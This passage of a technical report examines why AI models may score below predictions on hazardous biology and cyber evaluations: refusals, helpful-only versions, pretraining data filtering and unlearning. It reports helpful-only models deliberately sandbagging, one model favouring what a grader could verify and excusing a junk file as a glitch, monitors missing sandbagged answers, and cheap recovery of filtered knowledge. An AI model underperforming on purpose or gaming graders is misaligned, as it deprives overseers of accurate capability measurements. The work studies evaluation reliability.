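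The predicted score has to come from the same conditions too. If a reviewer estimates a test's difficulty from models that ran without safeguards, and the developer reports a new model's score with safeguards on, most of the shortfall will come from the mismatch. Mixing the two conditions in the earlier data makes the typical prediction error very large, which can hide a real shortfall.

### Correcting a score for refusals

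A developer that has counted the refusals can adjust the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a language model released in September 2026, gives both raw and adjusted scores for four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI identifies refusals with probes (small automatic detectors) and counts each one as a success to get a conservative upper bound.

A smaller correction excludes the refused questions by dividing the raw score by the share of questions that remain. The third column below shows the result, with the gap between OpenAI's raw and adjusted scores as the refusal rate. The last column shows the levels OpenAI treats as notable, which it bases on human experts' performance.

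| Test | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Notable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra got 38 right, lost 16 to refusals or safe completions, and attempted the other six but got them wrong. Its raw score is well below the expert level of 80%, but both corrected scores are above it.

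On ProtocolQA, by contrast, Astra would have scored only 45% even if it had answered every refused question correctly, which is below the 54% that OpenAI uses as the notable level. Refusals can't explain that gap unless the probes missed many of them, which is possible if many of the answers were partial.

Because refusals count as successes, a model that refused every question would get an adjusted score of 100%, and training a model to refuse more raises its adjusted score. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training, not to greater ability. An adjusted score that reaches the prediction therefore doesn't show that there is no shortfall. The raw and adjusted scores are better treated as the two ends of a range. If the prediction is above the range, something other than the refusals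 the developer counted lowered the score. If the prediction is within the range, refusals could explain the shortfall.

SecureBio, which tested Astra before its release, instead left refusals out and reported a score of 57.8% on its virology test. This method works only if the refused questions were about as hard for the model as the others, and there is little reason to expect that. Models tend to refuse the questions that look most hazardous, which may also be the most specialised. Two models can also refuse different questions, so their corrected scores may cover different parts of the test. Astra scored 61.6% on WCB, another SecureBio question set, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 67.6%. Astra may be weaker there, or the two models may have answered different questions.

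### Helpful-only versions and their flaws

Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this guesswork, because the score of a model that doesn't refuse needs no correction for refusals. Developers don't always have such a version. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier version without refusals. The developer then has to make one.

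A developer can make a version of the model that refuses less in a few ways. It can branch off during training and leave out the safety training. It can train the finished model further on examples of a model complying with harmful requests, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning that rewards compliance. With access to the model's weights, it can also suppress the internal activity associated with refusing, a technique called abliteration.

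Further training can remove most refusals without much damage to the model's knowledge. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6% on a standard set of harmful prompts, and from 46% to 8% on open-ended chemistry requests. Its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry stayed at 64%. None of the five models' scores changed by more than two points on those questions or on a general benchmark of common sense.

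Scores for the open-ended chemistry answers were much less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 15%, even though it now answered far more of the requests. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 15% to 23%, and the smallest model fell from 15% to 5%. Bowen and colleagues don't put much weight on these figures, partly because their automatic judge gave some models a higher accuracy than was possible given how often those models refused. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a model could have correctly answered the questions it refused.

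Tests on a helpful-only version can still understate a model's ability, because the version may still refuse some requests. In 2026, researchers examined five helpful-only models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 version still often refused harmful prompts, and the Opus 4.5 version did so to some extent. The Sonnet 4.5 version also often expressed regret when the researchers asked about a harmful answer it had just given, which suggests that the training had changed its behavior more than its character. A model like that might start refusing partway through a task with hundreds of steps.

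More importantly for capability tests, removing refusals does not necessarily remove sandbagging. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the normal version, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise. The helpful-only version put the goal first. Most dangerous-capability tests contain no such goal, so this may rarely matter in practice.

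The other side effects were broader. Some models gave harmful advice unprompted or expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Most endorsed users' delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse. These faults matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use such a model for research, but they probably have little effect on whether it can answer a virology question.

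To find the cause, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Training the models simply to comply produced many of the same faults. The same amount of training on harmless data did not make the models broadly misaligned, so the compliance examples were probably responsible. Teaching the models a written description of a helpful-only character reduced several faults, but when the researchers also trained them on synthetic documents about that character, the models sandbagged more on the arithmetic test. The way a developer trains a helpful-only model can therefore affect the model's scores.

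OpenAI's results show how close the two versions can be. On three new biology tests it ran both the standard Astra and a helpful-only one:

| Test | Standard version | Helpful-only version | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in the SHP2 protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | Higher |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | 13.13 | 12.58 | Lower |

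The helpful-only version did slightly better than the standard version on two tests and slightly worse on the SHP2 test, so refusals evidently weren't lowering the standard version's scores much. For SHP2, OpenAI sensibly uses the better of the two results. A developer that tests only a helpful-only version should at least report how often it still refused and how it compares with the standard version on harmless benchmarks. A lower score on those benchmarks would suggest that the extra training damaged the model.

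### The case for publishing both scores

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish dangerous-capability scores from before and after mitigations (refusal training and filters), because neither score alone shows both what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

Their survey covered models from 2024 and the start of 2025, and found that few developers did both. OpenAI did best, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often these still refused, and didn't report results with mitigations in place. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 used only the version with mitigations. Google noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors but didn't give a rate. Meta summarized its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear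 which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported neither type of test in detail.

Outside testing was little help in finding out whether refusals or safeguards lowered the score. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK AI Safety Institute mostly tested models with mitigations in place, possibly because they had no access to versions without them.

Bowen and colleagues needed to measure ability without access to helpful-only versions. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry from the WMDP test, which are technical enough to reflect dangerous knowledge but mild enough that models almost never refuse them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that an attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

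| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The two OpenAI models had about the same chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests at least three times as often as o1. Someone who tested o1 only with the open-ended requests could easily have concluded that it had far less knowledge than GPT-4o. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The gap between GPT-4o and the other three models is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the differences among those three mean very little.

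Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues' *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, sorts the models by whether they exceed 60% accuracy and 20% compliance. GPT-4o exceeds both limits, o1 exceeds only the first, and the remaining two exceed neither. The authors stress that these limits are arbitrary. The experiment also offers a check for cases where no helpful-only version of a model is available. If the model does well on multiple-choice questions about a subject but badly on open requests about it, refusals are a likely reason, though writing a full answer is also harder than recognising one.

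A developer could argue that it doesn't need both scores because one good safety argument is enough, either that the model lacks the ability or that it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that a model that can do no harm today still provides useful evidence about whether the safeguards will hold on its successors. They concede that someone could steal a helpful-only version, but they think strict access controls can deal with that risk. Even if one argument is enough, a developer that relies on the model's lack of ability needs a score that refusals didn't lower, however reliable those refusals are.

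### Which version produced which score

Recent system cards contain more information than those in the survey, but readers have to piece it together. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 states near the start that, unless otherwise specified, every evaluation used the final snapshot of the model and included safeguards. Taken literally, this means safeguards could have lowered any score reported without further comment.

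The default rule is unclear because "safeguards" could mean either the model's own safety training or external classifiers. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic writes that the figures in the card reflect the model before deployment-time mitigations such as classifiers. That statement is compatible with the default rule if "safeguards" in the rule means safety training. But the mitigations Anthropic describes in the cyber chapter are classifiers, so "without safeguards" there may mean only that the classifiers were off and the model could still refuse.

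Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some of its cyber tests as running "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing.

The ambiguity makes little difference to Opus 4.8's CyberGym score. The model solved 78.8% of the tasks, so leftover refusals can't have lowered its score by more than 21.2 points. The ambiguity matters much more for the Firefox test, where Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in only 8.8% of trials. Most of the failures were probably due to lack of skill, since the model often got halfway to an exploit, but Anthropic doesn't report how many were refusals.

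Anthropic doesn't name the model version it tested on the pages that give its biology scores. More than a hundred pages later, in a discussion of sandbagging, it explains that safety-trained models tend to refuse some of its tests on known biological weapons, so it runs those tests on helpful-only versions. The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about their main tests.

| Model | Test | Version behind the score |
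|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | AI research and development | Final version with safety training |
| Opus 4.8 | Virology and DNA-screening tests | Helpful-only for at least some of them |
| Opus 4.8 | Packaging of viral shells | Version with safety training |
| Opus 4.8 | Cyber tests | With and without safeguards, but the model may still refuse in the runs without them |
| Astra | Four troubleshooting tests | Version with safety training, plus an adjusted score |
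| Astra | SHP2, cell entry and viral evolution | Both versions |
| Astra | Packaging of viral shells | One score, no version named |
| Astra | SecureBio's question sets | Pre-release version, refusals left out |
| Astra | SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening | Helpful-only version |
| Astra | ExploitBench | No version named |

A missing version label matters when the score is low, because refusals could have lowered it. OpenAI doesn't say which version of Astra was tested on ExploitBench, but Astra scored 100%, so refusals can't have lowered the score.

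### Looking for refusals in the transcripts

A developer can also read the test transcripts. Anthropic sampled 780 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.8 to look for refusals and sandbagging: 240 from AI research tests of the final model, 500 chosen at random from biology tests of a helpful-only version, and all 40 from the viral packaging test.

Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and separately for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then read the five transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second, all of which came from the DNA-screening test. In four of them, the helpful-only model struggled with conflicting requirements in the task. In one of these four, the model also reasoned about what a grader could check and favoured the part that was easier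 to verify. In the fifth, the model wrote a file with one trivial line repeated hundreds of times, attributed this to an editor glitch and then produced a proper script. Anthropic found no clear signs of deliberate sandbagging in any of the transcripts.

This is fairly strong evidence that open refusals were rare in the biology tests. If they had occurred in more than about 0.6% of the transcripts, a random sample of 500 would very probably have included at least one. This assumes the grader would have spotted it, which seems safe for a plain refusal. The result also makes refusals a less likely reason for the plateau in the Opus models' virology scores, at least for Opus 4.8, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 500 transcripts came from the virology test.

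The review is weaker evidence about hidden underperformance. Anthropic calls it lightweight and doesn't report how often the grader catches known cases. OpenAI tested detection of known cases by telling Astra to underperform on WMDP, which cut its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. With the instruction removed from the transcripts, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught almost none of the sandbagged answers. On a multiple-choice test, a deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake.

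The sample also contained no cyber transcripts, so it can't show whether Opus 4.8 was still refusing in the cyber tests run without safeguards. A similar review of the failed Firefox trials would help, and Anthropic could report the number of refusals without publishing anything dangerous.

To use a low score as evidence of low ability, a reviewer needs test results from a helpful-only version that complies, or equivalent evidence, such as a count showing that the standard version almost never refused. If the developer has neither, refusals may well explain the score, but the score is then no reassurance about what the model can do.

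## Checking whether hazardous material was filtered from the pretraining data

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and papers. If a helpful-only version of the model tries to answer hazardous questions but still scores far below its predicted level, the developer may have removed the relevant material from that collection, so the model never learned it.

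Filtering would be a reassuring explanation for a low score, because it would mean the score is roughly accurate. But a developer can claim it in a single sentence, so a reviewer needs to know which scores filtering has lowered in experiments, and by how much.

### How a filter works

The developer decides what to remove and collects labelled examples of hazardous and harmless text. It trains a classifier, usually a small model, on these examples and uses it to score how hazardous each document in the pretraining data looks. The developer then replaces the documents that score above a chosen threshold with other text and trains the AI model from scratch on the filtered data.

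*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares six kinds of classifier for detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest looked for the names of dangerous agents, and one of the most expensive prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge documents against written rules. The team compared them by F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that catches every hazardous document and flags no harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on the whole collection. The team instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, which scored 0.94.

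A classifier with a good F1 score can still make a poor filter. When the team combined the small model with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier in two steps, the resulting filter slightly raised scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to compare the classifiers. A developer can therefore run a sensible-looking filter in good faith without measurably reducing the model's dangerous capabilities.

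The filter's threshold also matters, because a lower one catches more hazardous documents but discards more ordinary biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first searched each document for specialist terms taken from papers related to biological threats. Documents with at least two of these terms, 8.42% of the main collection, could then go to a small classifier for review. In the last stage of training, which used more specialised text, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the documents and one of 0.0105 removed 4.96%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

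Dropping a whole document because one sentence is hazardous wastes the harmless text around it. An article about growing vegetables might mention *E. coli* once, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

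Replacing the removed text matters mainly for measuring the effect of filtering, because a model trained on less text may be worse at everything. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered collection from a larger pool so that it was as big as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that contained suspicious terms but passed the classifier, which kept the amount of science about the same.

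### Why Anthropic calls 2.9 points a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested both on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Bowen and colleagues used for chemistry. The unfiltered model got 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing should get 25% by guessing, so the team measured only the part of the score above that:

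share of ability kept = (filtered score − 25%) / (unfiltered score − 25%)

This gives 5.8 / 8.7, or 67%, so the filter removed 33% of the measured ability. That percentage describes the filter's effect fairly, but a reviewer who sees it might expect a much larger gap than 2.9 points. Even a filter that removed all of the measured ability would have lowered the unfiltered model's score by only 8.7 points.

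The 33% is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points if the ±0.4 points Anthropic gives for each score are standard errors. At the threshold the team chose, filtering caused no significant drop on harmless chemistry and biology questions, general knowledge, maths, prose or code.

### Larger effects in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two of the specialist terms. Their weak filter did the same for the main collection, but in the last stage it kept any such documents that the classifier judged harmless.

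They measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions, which are easy to game because always picking the longest answer gets 46%. So they removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options from the model and measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The table compares scores on both versions with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

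| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

In research led by EleutherAI, the best filtered models score near random chance when the answer options are hidden. When the models can see the options, they score 9 to 10 points above chance, probably because they can rule out implausible answers without knowing the right one. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* describes these models as near random chance, which is true only when the options are hidden.

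The team also trained filtered models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong, and the models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The team suspects that familiarity with biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate a filtered model's knowledge.

The team also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of papers on the removed subjects. Their scores improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Training them on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the knowledge.

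Giving a model the information in its prompt was much more effective. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore perform well on any task where the missing facts are easy to find online.

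### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These are far smaller than the models developers usually write system cards for, so it matters whether the effect of filtering grows or shrinks with size. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to measure the effect directly, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

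Their largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. Prediction improves slowly as computing power increases, so these factors don't mean that test scores fall 30-fold or 7,000-fold. In multiple-choice tests, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left scores in other subjects unchanged.

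Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They removed cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in the Lisp programming language but kept virology. Larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects but kept up on virology and general text. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which they can learn only from text on that subject.

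The trend depends on finding the hazardous text. When half the data had no labels, Roland and colleagues' filter let that half through. The filtered models then did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training.

### Protein and genome models

Developers also filter the data for biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, they compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements.

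From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation with the measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins both rose by about 0.23, so the filter was selective. Most of the loss was in one viral family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered model had learned best. The team trained only one model per setting, so the exact figures could change with another run.

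Training on the removed proteins restored the missing ability to the unfiltered level, even in the largest model, for less than 80 dollars of computing time. By a similar calculation, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one run of the 305-million-token retraining in Deep Ignorance would cost about 50 dollars for someone who already had the papers.

Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins restored some of its viral ability, raising its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training. A developer that trains a filtered model further on permitted biology may therefore unintentionally weaken the filter's effect.

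*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports similar problems with Evo 2, a genome model trained without data on viruses that infect humans. After fifty steps of fine-tuning on related viruses, which took less than an hour on one processor, Evo 2 predicted the missing kind of virus well. Even without fine-tuning, its internal activations contained useful information about the effects of viral mutations, which the researchers extracted with a simple predictor.

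The predictor built on Evo 2, which was trained on filtered data, did about as well as one built on an unfiltered protein model. Because the comparison didn't use an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, it can't show how much the filter removed. The recovered ability was also weak, with a correlation of only about 0.2. Still, a low score from Evo 2's normal output wouldn't show that the information was absent from the model.

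### The pattern a filter should leave

If a developer filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, the model should fall furthest below its predicted score on questions that require it to recall facts from that field. The shortfall should be larger when the model has to produce an answer than when it can choose from a list.

The wrong answers should also look like ignorance. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often wrote fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A transcript full of correct reasoning that ends in a wrong choice would be hard to explain by filtering.

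If filtering caused the low score, scores in neighbouring science should stay the same or fall slightly, and general reasoning should barely change. If a model is equally weak at hazardous virology and school biology, either the filter was very crude or something else lowered both scores.

If hazardous material was filtered from the pretraining data, giving the model documents that contain it should restore much of the model's performance. Recovery doesn't prove that the developer filtered the data, because any model that reads well can find an answer in a paper. It mostly helps to rule out other causes, since a model that refuses to discuss a subject will probably still refuse when given the paper. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous material, did badly even when the answer was in the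 prompt.

A biology filter should also have little effect on cyber scores or on long tasks with tools. None of these experiments tested such tasks directly, but Chen and colleagues found no significant change in code, and Rathi and Radford found none in science subjects outside biology and medicine. If a developer says it filtered biology data, and the model falls as far short on CyberGym as on virology, the filter can't be the main reason for both.

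Filtering cyber material is possible, but there is less evidence that it works. Roland and colleagues' filtered models got worse at predicting the text of security papers, but that doesn't show that they got worse at breaking into software. A model can learn a lot about exploits from ordinary code and debugging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and uses offensive hacking as its example.

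Every version of a model from the same pretraining run should have the same gap if filtering caused it. If the safety-trained version scores 45% and the helpful-only version scores 70%, the safety-trained version already contained the knowledge needed to score higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an extreme example. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data, but the released model scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions only because it refused them. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to use a web browser for biology, it beat the human expert baseline.

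### Comparing a 20-point shortfall with the experiments

Suppose a general index predicts that a model will score 70% on a four-option test of hazardous biology, and the developer reports 50%. No experiment described here lowered a multiple-choice WMDP score by as much as 20 points. But the unfiltered models in those experiments were weak, so their scores had less room to fall.

The share of ability lost is a better comparison. The hypothetical model was predicted to score 45 points above guessing but scored only 25 above, so it lost 44%. The last column of the table shows how many points a model with a predicted score of 70% would lose if a filter removed the same share as in each experiment. The ranges for O'Brien and colleagues cover all four filter combinations they tried.

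| Experiment | Points lost | Share of ability lost | Loss from a predicted 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2.9 | 33% | 15 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues, options shown | 6–9 | 35–50% | 16–22 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues, options hidden | 10–12 | 84–100% | 38–45 points |

On a multiple-choice test, a 20-point shortfall is near the top of the range, so a thorough filter could plausibly explain all of it. A filter like Anthropic's would explain about 15 points, leaving 5 due to other causes.

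Whether filtering can explain a shortfall depends heavily on the predicted score. If the prediction had been 40%, missing knowledge could have lowered the score by only 15 points, to the 25% expected from guessing. A 20-point shortfall would put the score at 20%, which ignorance alone doesn't explain. If the test has enough questions to rule out chance, a score that low suggests refusals, a grading fault or deliberate wrong answers.

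The prediction also has to come from models whose training data was filtered less than the tested model's. Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers do some basic filtering. If the models behind the prediction had filtered data too, the predicted score already reflects an ordinary amount of filtering, and the developer would have to show that its own filter was stronger than usual.

WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge, while the Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting of practical laboratory problems. None of these experiments measured how filtering affects troubleshooting, so the table is a poor guide to a shortfall on the virology test. Filtering may affect troubleshooting less than factual recall if a model can work out the problem from general laboratory knowledge, or more if the answer depends on details that appear in only a few papers.

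### From small models to frontier models

Filtering became more effective as models got larger in three separate sets of experiments, which is the main reason to expect a similar or larger effect in frontier models. Two sets used text and one used proteins, so the trend probably isn't an artifact of one method. But the largest model in any of them had 5 billion parameters, and the text experiments measured the trend by how well models predicted text, not by test scores.

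The strongest reason for doubt is that no classifier catches everything. A filter might catch 95% of hazardous documents. If a frontier developer trains on 20 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues did, and hazardous documents are equally common in it, the filter would miss as many hazardous documents as the smaller collection contained in total. A larger model may also learn more from each one. The frontier model could then know as much hazardous biology as the small unfiltered model did, although an unfiltered frontier model would presumably know far more.

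It isn't obvious which consideration matters more. Rathi and Radford's filters were also imperfect, yet they became more effective as the models and their training data grew. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less data, need more extensive filtering. Frontier models also get a lot of further training on scientific and technical problems, and these experiments don't show how much hazardous ability that training might restore.

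The breadth of the filter probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a niche scientific topic also seems to protect less durably than removing a whole field. A developer that wants its model to stay useful to biologists has good reason to filter narrowly, and a narrow filter is less likely to have a large, lasting effect.

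Some developers may combine filtering with training that suppresses hazardous knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. A similar method could produce a larger shortfall than the table suggests, but a reviewer could account for it only if the developer disclosed it.

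### What developers disclose

Most disclosures are too vague to show whether filtering lowered a model's score. Anthropic's system cards have described data cleaning methods that include "deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text, whether or not it is hazardous. Classification could mean sorting documents by hazard, language or quality. Chen and colleagues describe their filter in detail but don't say whether Anthropic used it for any released Claude model.

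A heading that mentions "safety" can mislead readers into assuming that hazardous material was filtered out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on safety filtering of pretraining data, but the section covers only duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future models. Filtering of this kind would not lower a virology score.

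*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general scores whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained o4-mini to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology. The researchers concluded that filtering had not been an easy way to reduce biology capability.

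Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of ineffective filtering, but the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data. OpenAI doesn't say whether o4-mini's data went through the weapons filter. If it did, both models would have the same gap, and the comparison couldn't reveal it.

Halving the data is also a weak intervention, because most facts appear in more than one place. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in ten documents would have a 99.9% chance of surviving. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the weapons filter did, but it shows that a developer can remove a lot of biology text without causing a visible shortfall.

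A developer's statement that it filtered its data does not show what it removed, how much hazardous text got through, or whether the model became less capable. Chen and colleagues could have made the same statement about their two-step filter as about their successful one. To support a claim that filtering caused a shortfall, a developer could name the subjects it filtered, give the share of documents it removed, and train two small models, one with the filter and one without. It could do all of this without publishing the hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, models and removal rates, and withheld only the documents they had filtered out.

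## Checking whether hazardous knowledge was unlearned after pretraining

A developer that left hazardous material in the pretraining data can still try to remove the knowledge afterwards through machine unlearning, a short extra round of training applied to the finished model. This takes much less compute than filtering the data and training again, and it can lower a score further than the filters did. But the low score is harder to trust, because the model may still have the knowledge in a form that ordinary test questions don't elicit.

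### How unlearning works

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set contains harmless text. The developer then trains the model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, with one term for each set:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The forget term shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain term grows if the model gets worse on the retain set. A high α protects general ability but may leave more hazardous knowledge usable. In the simplest version, called gradient difference, the forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so the model learns to predict hazardous text badly.

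The best-known method came out with the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, called it representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as it reads. If M(t) stands for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads token t, the two terms are:

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

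L_retain = average over harmless tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_original(t)‖²

Here u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c controls how far along it the activations should go. The forget term pushes activations on hazardous text towards something meaningless, which later layers can't process properly. The retain term keeps activations on harmless text close to those of the original model.

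Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open models. They trained only on biology papers and GitHub documents about the same subjects as the WMDP questions, not on the questions themselves. Of the three tests, MMLU measures general knowledge, and guessing gives 25% on each.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
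| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU removed 82–89% of the models' above-chance accuracy on the biology questions and 79–84% on the cyber questions. The pretraining filters removed 33–50% on biology questions with the answer options shown. If RMU worked equally well on a model with a predicted biology score of 70%, the model would lose 37 to 40 points and score 30–33%, only a little above chance.

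A 20-point shortfall from a prediction of 70% is therefore smaller than RMU at full strength would likely cause. The developer could have applied RMU more weakly or used a less effective method. Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B, which left its biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% but also cut its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. Damage that broad would also lower the model's general index, and therefore its predicted score.

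### Removed or only suppressed

Unlearning widened the ability gap if it removed the hazardous knowledge, but only the measurement gap if the model still has that knowledge and can't use it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a developer has fully removed the answer, the model's weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the answer been the other year. Formally, if θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the answer, their mutual information is zero:

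I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can directly calculate whether unlearning removed knowledge from a large model, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Li and colleagues thought RMU, an unlearning method, did more than hide the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got Yi-34B to answer a hazardous question in each subject within 50 steps, but still got gibberish from an unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

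That evidence is weaker than it looks. The jailbreak test used one question per subject and an earlier version of the method. Deeb and Roger also point out that such classifiers can miss information in the weights, and that other researchers have jailbroken RMU models with attacks written by hand.

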